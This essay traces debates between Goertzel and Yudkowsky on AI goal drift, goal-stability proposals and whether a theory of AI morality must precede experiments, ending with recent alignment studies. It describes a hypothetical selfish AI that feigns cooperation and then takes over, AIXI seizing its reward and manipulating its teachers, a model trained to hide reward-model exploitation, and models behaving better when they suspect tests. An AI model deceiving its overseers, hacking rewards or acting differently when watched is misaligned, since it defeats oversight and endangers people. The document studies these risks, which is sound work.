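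Goertzel considered it almost inevitable that an AI rewriting itself would make a small mistake and become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this slightly wrong notion to guide its next rewrite. For example, an AI might simplify the way it recognises distress and stop noticing it in quiet people. Its next version would count a change that upsets only quiet people as harmless. Every rewrite would look Friendly to the AI making it, because the AI judges by the notion it has at the time. Goertzel added that the notion might drift even without any error.

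An obvious remedy is to give the AI a second goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing substantially. Goertzel thought this would be very hard to achieve, because a concept in Novamente is defined by its links to all the others. Even if the Friendliness node always looked the same, a substantial rewrite would change many of those links, and with them the node's meaning. A superhuman AI might invent a way to keep the meaning fixed, but perhaps only after the meaning had already changed.

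This argument is sound but limited, because Friendly AI does not need the concept's full meaning to stay fixed. A child who learns that whales are mammals changes the links of "whale" but still means the same animals. If the AI treats its description of Friendliness as a guess about something outside the description, as Yudkowsky wanted, some changes to the links will be improvements. But whatever specifies what the guess is about also consists of nodes and links, so it can drift too.

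Storing the original description safely would not be enough either. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) treat preserving information and executing intentions as separate problems. Digital error correction can preserve a text exactly, but a mind that has changed may interpret it differently.

Goertzel tentatively suggested that a Novamente that lived among Friendly humans would be more likely to keep a human-like notion of Friendliness. He reasoned that people who talk to each other often tend to keep the same definitions of their concepts, which he called a key aspect of culture. He did not claim that this was certain to work. The suggestion also fits badly with what he had written in January 2001, because if AIs come to prefer each other's company, his account of culture implies that they will end up sharing each other's notion of Friendliness rather than ours.

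### Weather, or a mind that corrects itself

In a thread on "supergoal stability" two months later, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He wrote that people used to offer plausible informal arguments about the stability of weather systems, until Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s, and that nobody could still predict in detail how stable a given weather system would be. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would have to wait until researchers had AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment on.

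Yudkowsky answered on 3 May 2002 that a Friendly AI is an intelligent being that makes choices, and that a designer who sees its self-improvement as random drift will miss "the forces that make it more than random drift". He didn't think those forces would arise on their own. A designer who merely expects the AI to reason about morality as a thoughtful person does will fail, he argued, because the designer has to build whatever produces that behaviour in a person.

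The two descriptions are compatible. A room with a thermostat is also a dynamical system, and the thermostat keeps its temperature steady. Chaos is also weaker evidence for drift than the comparison with weather suggests, because July weather stays within familiar limits even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next July. Matt Gingell had attributed a similar picture to Yudkowsky in September 2000, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in reply. In that picture, an AI that starts well inside the region of good values can "orbit around as much as it likes" and never leave it. Whether it stays inside depends on how strongly something pulls it back, and Yudkowsky gave no reason in his May 2002 answer to think the pull would be strong enough.

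Goertzel feared that an AI could lose its concept of Friendliness over many rewrites, even if each one was likely to preserve it. As an invented example, suppose that each rewrite has a 99% chance of leaving the concept intact, and that any damage is permanent. The probability that the concept survives 100 rewrites is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each rewrite to be about 99.99% reliable.

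Now suppose the AI can find and repair its errors. Each rewrite adds 1 point of error, and the AI then corrects half of the total. The error is 0.5 points after the first rewrite, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it approaches 1 point but never exceeds it. Yudkowsky had roughly this kind of AI in mind, one that keeps making mistakes but does not keep drifting.

But the AI uses its concept of Friendliness to find the errors in that concept, so damage to the concept may also weaken the AI's ability to repair it. Suppose that the share of error the AI corrects is half, as before, when it carries no error into a rewrite, and falls steadily to zero as the carried error grows to some limit.

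| Ability to correct | Error after 10 rewrites | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Always half | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half at first, none at 10 points of error | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Half at first, none at 5 points of error | 2.0 | 3.3 | 81 |

With a limit of 10 points, the AI is nearly as safe as if its judgement never weakened, unless one very bad rewrite pushes the error past about 7.7 points, after which it never recovers. With a limit of 5 points, the error never settles. It rises slowly enough to look harmless for about twenty rewrites, but correction stops altogether after the 24th, and each later rewrite adds a full point.

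The dispute is about whether an AI's ability to correct its concept of Friendliness decays along with the concept, and how fast. If the AI can judge its concept of Friendliness only by that same concept, Goertzel is right to worry even about an AI that sincerely wants to stay Friendly. If it still counts people's objections as evidence, it can discover mistakes that its own judgement would miss, but only as long as it keeps listening to them after rewriting itself.

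### What Goertzel's mathematics proves

Goertzel's 2008 paper *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* represents self-referential goals with hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves, and treats self-modification as applying a function repeatedly. Goertzel said the paper proved nothing, and it did not settle how serious goal drift would be in practice.

Nick Tarleton, commenting on the post, objected to giving the AI an extra top-level goal of protecting its goals. He argued that if programmers can foresee situations in which abandoning a goal will look deceptively good, a capable AI can foresee them too and be wary, while the extra goal uses up resources that could have gone to helping people. The objection is good if the AI's judgement is sound. But Tarleton made an exception for a badly biased AI, and an AI whose idea of helping has already drifted is badly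 biased about the goal that needs protecting.

Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, offered an "informal but careful argument" that a special architecture wrapped around another AGI might preserve its initial goals through radical self-improvement. Ten years later Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, dismissed one tempting shortcut, which is to make part of the AI unchangeable. The changeable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, he argued, and the AI could ask, bribe or negotiate with others to alter them. He proposed a metagoal instead, a goal about how the AI's other goals may change. Each change should be smaller than the last by a fixed factor:

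d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c < 1

Here G(t) is the AI's goals at time t, N is a length of time, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are. If the first change is 1 point and c is 0.5, all the changes add up to less than 2 points. If c is 0.99, they could add up to nearly 100.

Goertzel supports the proposal with the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a function always brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads from every starting point to the same end point. He assumes without proof that an AI with this metagoal behaves on average like such a function. He calls the proofs rough sketches and lists seven ways in which the assumption could fail. The AI might put too little effort into the metagoal, or noise or a rare catastrophe might overwhelm it. The measure d might miss changes that matter, the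 AI's behaviour might jump abruptly, or there might be several places where it can settle. Self-modification might also gradually work around the metagoal, the same worry as in March 2002.

There is another problem that more rigour would not fix. Two AIs can both obey the metagoal perfectly, each making smaller and smaller changes, and settle on quite different goals without ever coming closer together. So obeying the metagoal does not make an AI's self-rewriting a contraction in the theorem's sense. If it were a contraction, every starting point would lead to the same final goals, and whether the AI began Friendly would make no difference. That is uncomfortably close to what Goertzel said about genetic algorithms in 2001. Preserving good values instead requires that an AI which starts near them stay near them.

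Noise widens the gap. Goertzel expects random disturbances to leave a small, steady tremor in the goals, and compares the AI to a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring slowed by friction. The metagoal as he writes it acts like the friction, but nothing in it acts like the spring, which would pull the goals back toward their original state. It compares each change with the previous change, not with the original goals, so many small random changes could still add up to a large one.

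Two of the paper's variants loosen the metagoal further. In one, the AI may also revise d, the measure of how far its goals have moved, provided that the new measure is close to d, as measured by d itself. Goertzel thinks the process could still settle if some fixed measure exists by which all the changes shrink. In the other, which he calls moderated goal evolution, the AI's goals may keep changing indefinitely at a limited pace. This prevents sudden reversals, but an AI that moves 1 point per interval can be 100 points from its starting values after 100 intervals.

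### Goals that repair themselves

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, use a contraction condition that allows for a constant amount of error, ε, at every step:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, where c < 1

F is the function that updates the agent's goals and moods, and x and y are two of its possible states. Under this rule, the gap between two such states eventually shrinks to about ε/(1 − c). If c and ε are both 0.5, the limit is 1 point, the same as for the AI that always corrects half its error. The two authors present the condition as a design requirement, so a builder would still have to show that a particular agent meets it.

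In 2026, Goertzel supplied the restoring mechanism that had been missing. In *Goals That Grow Back*, an essay written during that year's AGI conference, he asks what would happen if someone deleted the explicit statement of a goal from an AI. In most present systems, the goal would be gone. An AI "possesses" a goal, in his sense, if its memories, habits and reasoning rebuild the goal and its control over behaviour. The requirement is now that the AI move closer to securely holding the intended goal, after accidental damage as well as after deliberate changes.

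Goertzel's main result covers the combined effect of deliberate changes, damage and repair. If repair between changes always reduces the distance from the original values by more than the next change and any new damage increase it, total drift stays below a fixed limit through any number of rewrites. Otherwise, the values can disappear in a finite number of steps, each of which seems acceptable on its own. Goertzel says a companion paper contains the proofs. They establish what follows if repair is fast enough, but not whether it is fast enough in any actual AI.

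Researchers could measure this by copying an AI into a sandbox, deleting the goal's statement or some of the memories that support it, and timing the recovery. Goertzel thought his team could do this with its current agents, but it had not yet done so. Goal drift remains unsolved in today's agents. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists inherited goal drift and accumulated errors among their weaknesses over long interactions, though losing track of a task is a milder problem than rewriting one's own values.

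Before the SL4 debate, Yudkowsky had already suggested that a goal could grow back. "Whack an integrated goal and it regenerates," he wrote in *Summary*, a message of February 1999. He advised giving the AI reasons for its goals, which would spread them through everything it knows. By September 2000, however, he saw a reason why Friendliness in particular might not benefit. The best chess move is the same whether the player's ultimate goal is Friendliness or hostility, and most tasks are like chess in this respect. The AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about its top goal, which would stay "crystalline and brittle" and, in Goertzel's later terms, have little to regrow from.

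A reader of *Goals That Grow Back* raised a different objection, that Goertzel's measure shows how far the AI has moved from its present goal but not whether the move was damage or a justified revision. A deeply held value might therefore return after a justified correction, just as it would after damage. Yudkowsky had designed external reference to prevent such resistance to correction. The sandbox test could be extended to check for it by giving the copy good evidence that its goal is wrong, letting it revise the goal, and observing whether the old one returns.

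## Whether a theory of AI morality must come before the experiments

Goertzel had always wanted to learn about AI values by building AIs and watching them. How much people could learn that way depends partly on how long an AI stays at a level they can study. The two men had disagreed about this since October 2000, when Yudkowsky hoped to persuade Goertzel to expect a hard takeoff, or at least to design for one.

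### Language or code first

In June 2002, in an SL4 thread on seed AI, Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about what a young AI would learn first. Yudkowsky expected its understanding of source code to develop well ahead of its understanding of human language. He reasoned that an AI can experiment with code, gather experience quickly and solve problems using its own concepts, whereas human language refers to an outside world that the AI hardly knows. Goertzel expected the reverse. He argued that most people can talk but can't program because programming takes complex inference, while conversation takes broad knowledge and mostly simple thinking.

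The order mattered because Goertzel expected people to influence the AI before it could drastically rewrite itself. By solving problems alongside people, it would absorb their ways of thinking without anyone spelling them out. He gave the example of mathematical proof, where textbooks rarely explain which strategies suit which problems and students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would extract such patterns from a record of human statements. He predicted that nothing would happen unless Goertzel knew in advance how it would work.

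Goertzel was closer to right about which abilities would come first. Today's language models learned language and code together from text people had written, and they picked up proof strategies and programming habits from examples, much as he described. They could do this well before any of them could redesign itself from the bottom up. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agent's code but not the underlying language model. In a February 2002 message to Yudkowsky, Goertzel had described a similar, brain-like kind of self-modification in which the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed.

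Yudkowsky was right that code is easy to practise on, since a computer can run a program and check the result without human help. But he was wrong to predict that nothing would happen. Engineers got these abilities without knowing in advance how training would produce them. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build first and understand later, but it leaves open what else the training produced.

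### How long the experiments could last

The question of speed came up again in May 2003, when Hibbard faulted Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for neglecting politics in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to give these AIs values such as profit and military power, unless the public forced the owners to do otherwise. Hibbard sent the critique to SL4 and the related AGI mailing list, and Yudkowsky answered on both.

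Goertzel thought much of the quarrel depended on takeoff speed. In a soft takeoff, regulation and peer review would have time to work, and he thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards of this kind. Much of the Singularity Institute's argument applied better to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he admitted was not very reassuring. Hibbard replied that years or even decades would separate the first intelligent machines from the Singularity, because a machine would need long experience to learn fine value judgements. He wanted regulation once machines showed real intelligence, but thought regulating them earlier would do harm.

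Hibbard's timetable suited Goertzel's research plan better than his own. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) expected the gap to be significantly shorter than those 16 years. If so, researchers would have to learn most of what they needed from AIs less capable than people, and hope that it still held for AIs far more capable.

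### The AI that seems to learn

Yudkowsky had attacked that hope early in 2003, in an exchange with Goertzel on the AGI list, not on SL4. He summarised Goertzel as believing that an informal theory of AI morality was good enough to start with, because programmers would learn the rest by raising a young AI. Goertzel replied that this was almost right but overstated his confidence. He was not sure an informal theory would be enough, and was open to discovering that safe progress required a systematic one. But he expected to discover this only by experimenting with AGI systems, and doubted that anyone yet knew enough to formulate such a theory.

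Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel was still relying on experience to learn whether he needed a theory. He argued that a programmer can make some mistakes and still see exactly the results he expects until the AI is too powerful to correct.

He gave the example of a programmer who believes that rational self-interest is the foundation of morality and that an AI can improve itself only at a steady, linear rate. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. While the AI depends on the programmer, cooperating does serve its interests, so it cooperates. The programmer concludes that the theory works.

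The AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to notice that the programmer was wrong about two facts. A superintelligence would in fact gain more by converting people into computing hardware than by trading with them, and the AI's intelligence is not growing linearly. The AI also understands deception, because the programmer could not explain the logic of cooperation without explaining what cooperation guards against. So it describes a prosperous future of trade between humans and AIs, and offers to design a much better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later it has turned the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky thought this would take much less than a year, but allowed the extra time because Goertzel expected slower growth.

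The example therefore holds even if takeoff takes longer than hours or days. A slower takeoff gives people more time to react, but they will not use that time if everything they see looks like success.

How much a programmer can learn from an AI's good behaviour depends on how often an AI that was only pretending to care about people would slip up. Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer thinks it equally likely that the AI cares and that it is pretending, and that a caring AI passes every test of its behaviour. If a pretending AI slips up in 5% of tests, independently each time, it has a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of passing sixty in a row. After sixty passes, the programmer can lower the probability of pretence from 50% to about 4.4%. But if a pretending AI never slips up while people can still stop it, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the AI passes.

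Goertzel's method works in the first case and fails in the second. The programmer cannot find out which case applies by running more tests of the same kind, and needs other evidence, such as from inspecting the AI's reasoning or from a theory of what its training is likely to have produced. Yudkowsky's example supports the need for such evidence, but it gives no reason to think the second case is the likely one. Goertzel replied that he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that supported even a rough estimate of its probability.

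### The AIXI challenge

Yudkowsky then proposed a test of Goertzel's judgement. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, and it needs unlimited computing power. Hutter also defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of limited length and running time. According to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of posts from the list, AIXItl in effect tries every program up to that length and runs the best, which makes it useless in practice. But its definition is complete, so nobody can answer an objection to it by promising to add a feature later, as Yudkowsky complained people did whenever he found a flaw in an informal design.

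Yudkowsky asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if shown that his strategy, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity in a way he had not foreseen. Accepting the loss would not require Goertzel to stop work on Novamente, only to admit that he was not yet ready to build an AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky said he had taken one such loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

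Goertzel answered that he had not thought hard about AIXI. He was typing his e-mails at about 90 words a minute between other tasks, and had to leave for a funding meeting in half an hour. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a spare moment showed little about what his whole team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better than he understood AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that being too busy to examine a danger does not reduce it.

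Goertzel had a fair point about spare moments, but his appeal to the team's understanding was weak. He had written in March 2002 that the team was very far from having the subtle understanding of Novamente's dynamics needed to predict what would become of its notion of Friendliness.

Yudkowsky also claimed that AIXItl could not solve some problems that people find easy. Shane Legg, another member of the list, guessed that he meant mathematical statements like Gödel's, which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky said he didn't, and predicted that AIXItl would recognise those better than people do. His argument used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both betray, they get 1 each, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim 0. Two exact copies in identical situations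 will make the same move, so each can get only 3 or 1, and should cooperate. But an agent that treats the other player's move as a fixed fact about the world will see that betrayal scores higher whatever the other does, so two copies of such an agent will betray each other and get 1 each.

The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* traces the criticism to a barrier in the mathematics between AIXI and its environment. AIXI reasons as though it were outside that environment, exchanging only perceptions and actions with it, but a real AI is a physical part of the world it is trying to understand. This serious flaw lowers the agent's score, but it does not show that human teachers would mistake a dangerous agent for a safe one.

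AIXI's pursuit of reward shows that more directly. AIXI has reason to behave well while people control its reward. Once it can produce the reward itself, it has reason to do so, like Novamente with its PleasureNode. Hutter acknowledged that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers, but he thought AIXI would probably leave its reward signal alone, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. That comparison understates the risk, because an agent that had secured its hardware and its reward would face no such consequences.

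Yudkowsky's argument about AIXI was good, and it is relevant to Novamente, but it covers only one kind of agent. Yudkowsky (2015) later compared AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics problem, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding more complicated cases. Someone who cannot predict how AIXI would behave is probably not ready to predict how a real AI system would, but understanding AIXI is not enough to make that prediction.

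### An unpublished theory against a missing test

Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel to accept not only that AI morality could fail silently, but that it had no significant chance of going right by accident. He had sounded less alarmed a year earlier, in February 2002, when he guessed that making a seed AI Friendly would take 10% of the effort, with another 10% for self-improvement and 80% for general intelligence. The two statements are compatible, because a small part of a job can still be indispensable. He told Goertzel that he had originally expected to find AI hard to get wrong, which would have let him relax.

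He argued that a moral AI must contain a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. The programmers would have to transfer it from existing people or repeat human evolution with impossible precision. An AI that merely spared humanity would need a shorter string, but building one deliberately would take just as much mastery of theory.

Goertzel objected that none of Yudkowsky's published writings had shown this. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the conclusion rested on theory that he had not written down and could not explain in less than a book. He suggested that Goertzel treat him like an expert in a distant field, by checking the conclusions Yudkowsky could explain and using those to decide how far to trust the rest. He meant the AIXI puzzles to serve as such checks.

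This is a reasonable way to judge an expert, but the checks have to be relevant to the claim. Seeing a flaw in a mathematical agent is evidence of skill with mathematical agents, but poor evidence about how often human teachers fail with an AI that they designed and raised to be kind. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could formally prove the claim about silent failure, because it depends on what mistakes people tend to make. His evidence was that every error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to silent failure. Goertzel could not examine those cases, or the critical string, in any detail. He also intended to teach the AI human values directly, so he was not relying on chance.

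Goertzel's position had a gap here too. He would adopt a systematic theory if experiments showed that he needed one, but he never specified what result would show this. If a silent failure looks like success, an apparently successful experiment could not assure him that he didn't need one. He could have seen this from the example of the selfish AI, without Yudkowsky's unpublished theory.

### The Scary Idea

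By 2010, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente had provided the first funding for OpenCog, and Goertzel had for a time held the title of Director of Research at the institute. The institute's supporters then filled the comments on his blog with warnings that OpenCog might kill everyone. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) used the name "Scary Idea" for their warning that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race.

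Goertzel could find no clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard the institute's supporters say. According to this argument, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might quickly lose them. The argument also assumed that a hard takeoff is fairly likely and that people could not stop it. If it began with an AI not designed to be provably Friendly, the result would probably have no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible and doubted the others. He considered human values robust because they had changed greatly over history and taken many forms.

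He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on current physics, which may change, and nobody can state "safe for humans" as a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with limited computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. These are good objections to a demand for proof, but in 2003 Yudkowsky had demanded only a theory good enough to predict which mistakes would stay hidden.

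Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Scientists would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He thought delay was also harmful, because people were dying of diseases that AGI might cure. He worried more about people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

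Apart from misuse, the only danger Goertzel considered for these early systems was that one might take off during the study. He thought this very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human. But the study could finish without incident and still produce a wrong theory if the robot butlers behaved well for reasons that would not apply to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had raised this objection with him seven years earlier, and Goertzel does not answer it in the essay.

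Goertzel repeated his complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute. He recalled that Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer in his class at Rutgers University, had told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she cited the poor odds that a random mind would be Friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and proposed instead a roughly human-like one with a Friendly-looking goal system, which people would raise carefully and bring into society. As he remembered it, she then fell back on the view that any risk at all called for great caution.

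Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. Goertzel said that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

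*Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft that appeared online weeks later, addressed the carefully raised AGI in nearly the words Goertzel had used. It argues that people must infer an AGI's concepts from outside because they cannot simply read them off the machine, and so they cannot reliably know whether an AGI that seems Friendly is Friendly, or safely test it. This was a better answer than the one about random minds because it concerned the AI that Goertzel wanted to build. Researchers could also check its claim once they had sufficiently advanced AIs.

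### What recent experiments found

Yudkowsky has since expanded his argument into a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies train modern AIs rather than design them in detail, so an AI's aims may differ from those its trainers wanted. They call for an international halt to AI development, because methods that work on a weaker AI must work the first time on one too powerful to correct. Goertzel was still combining theory with plans for experiments in 2026, when he proposed the sandbox test of whether deleted goals grow back.

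Other researchers have tested whether good behaviour can hide a different aim. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a language model documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI's answers during training. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate. They trained the language model to exploit many of the flaws and then to conceal that it was doing so. It also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

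Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to find it. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Goertzel can point out that three teams found a hidden aim by investigation, without a systematic theory of AI morality. But conversation alone was not enough, and a teacher raising a young AI has mostly conversation to work with. The successful teams also had an advantage they might not have elsewhere, because the researchers had planted the aim and the training data contained clear traces of it.

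Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to reduce covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained the models to reason about written principles against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

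That looks like the steady experimental progress Goertzel hoped for, but some of the fall may reflect models that had become better at recognising tests. The models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test, and the researchers found that this suspicion reduced covert behaviour. The researchers discovered this problem by experiment, which supports Goertzel's position, but they relied largely on reading the models' reasoning. A more capable model that hid its suspicion would produce the same results as one that had really improved.
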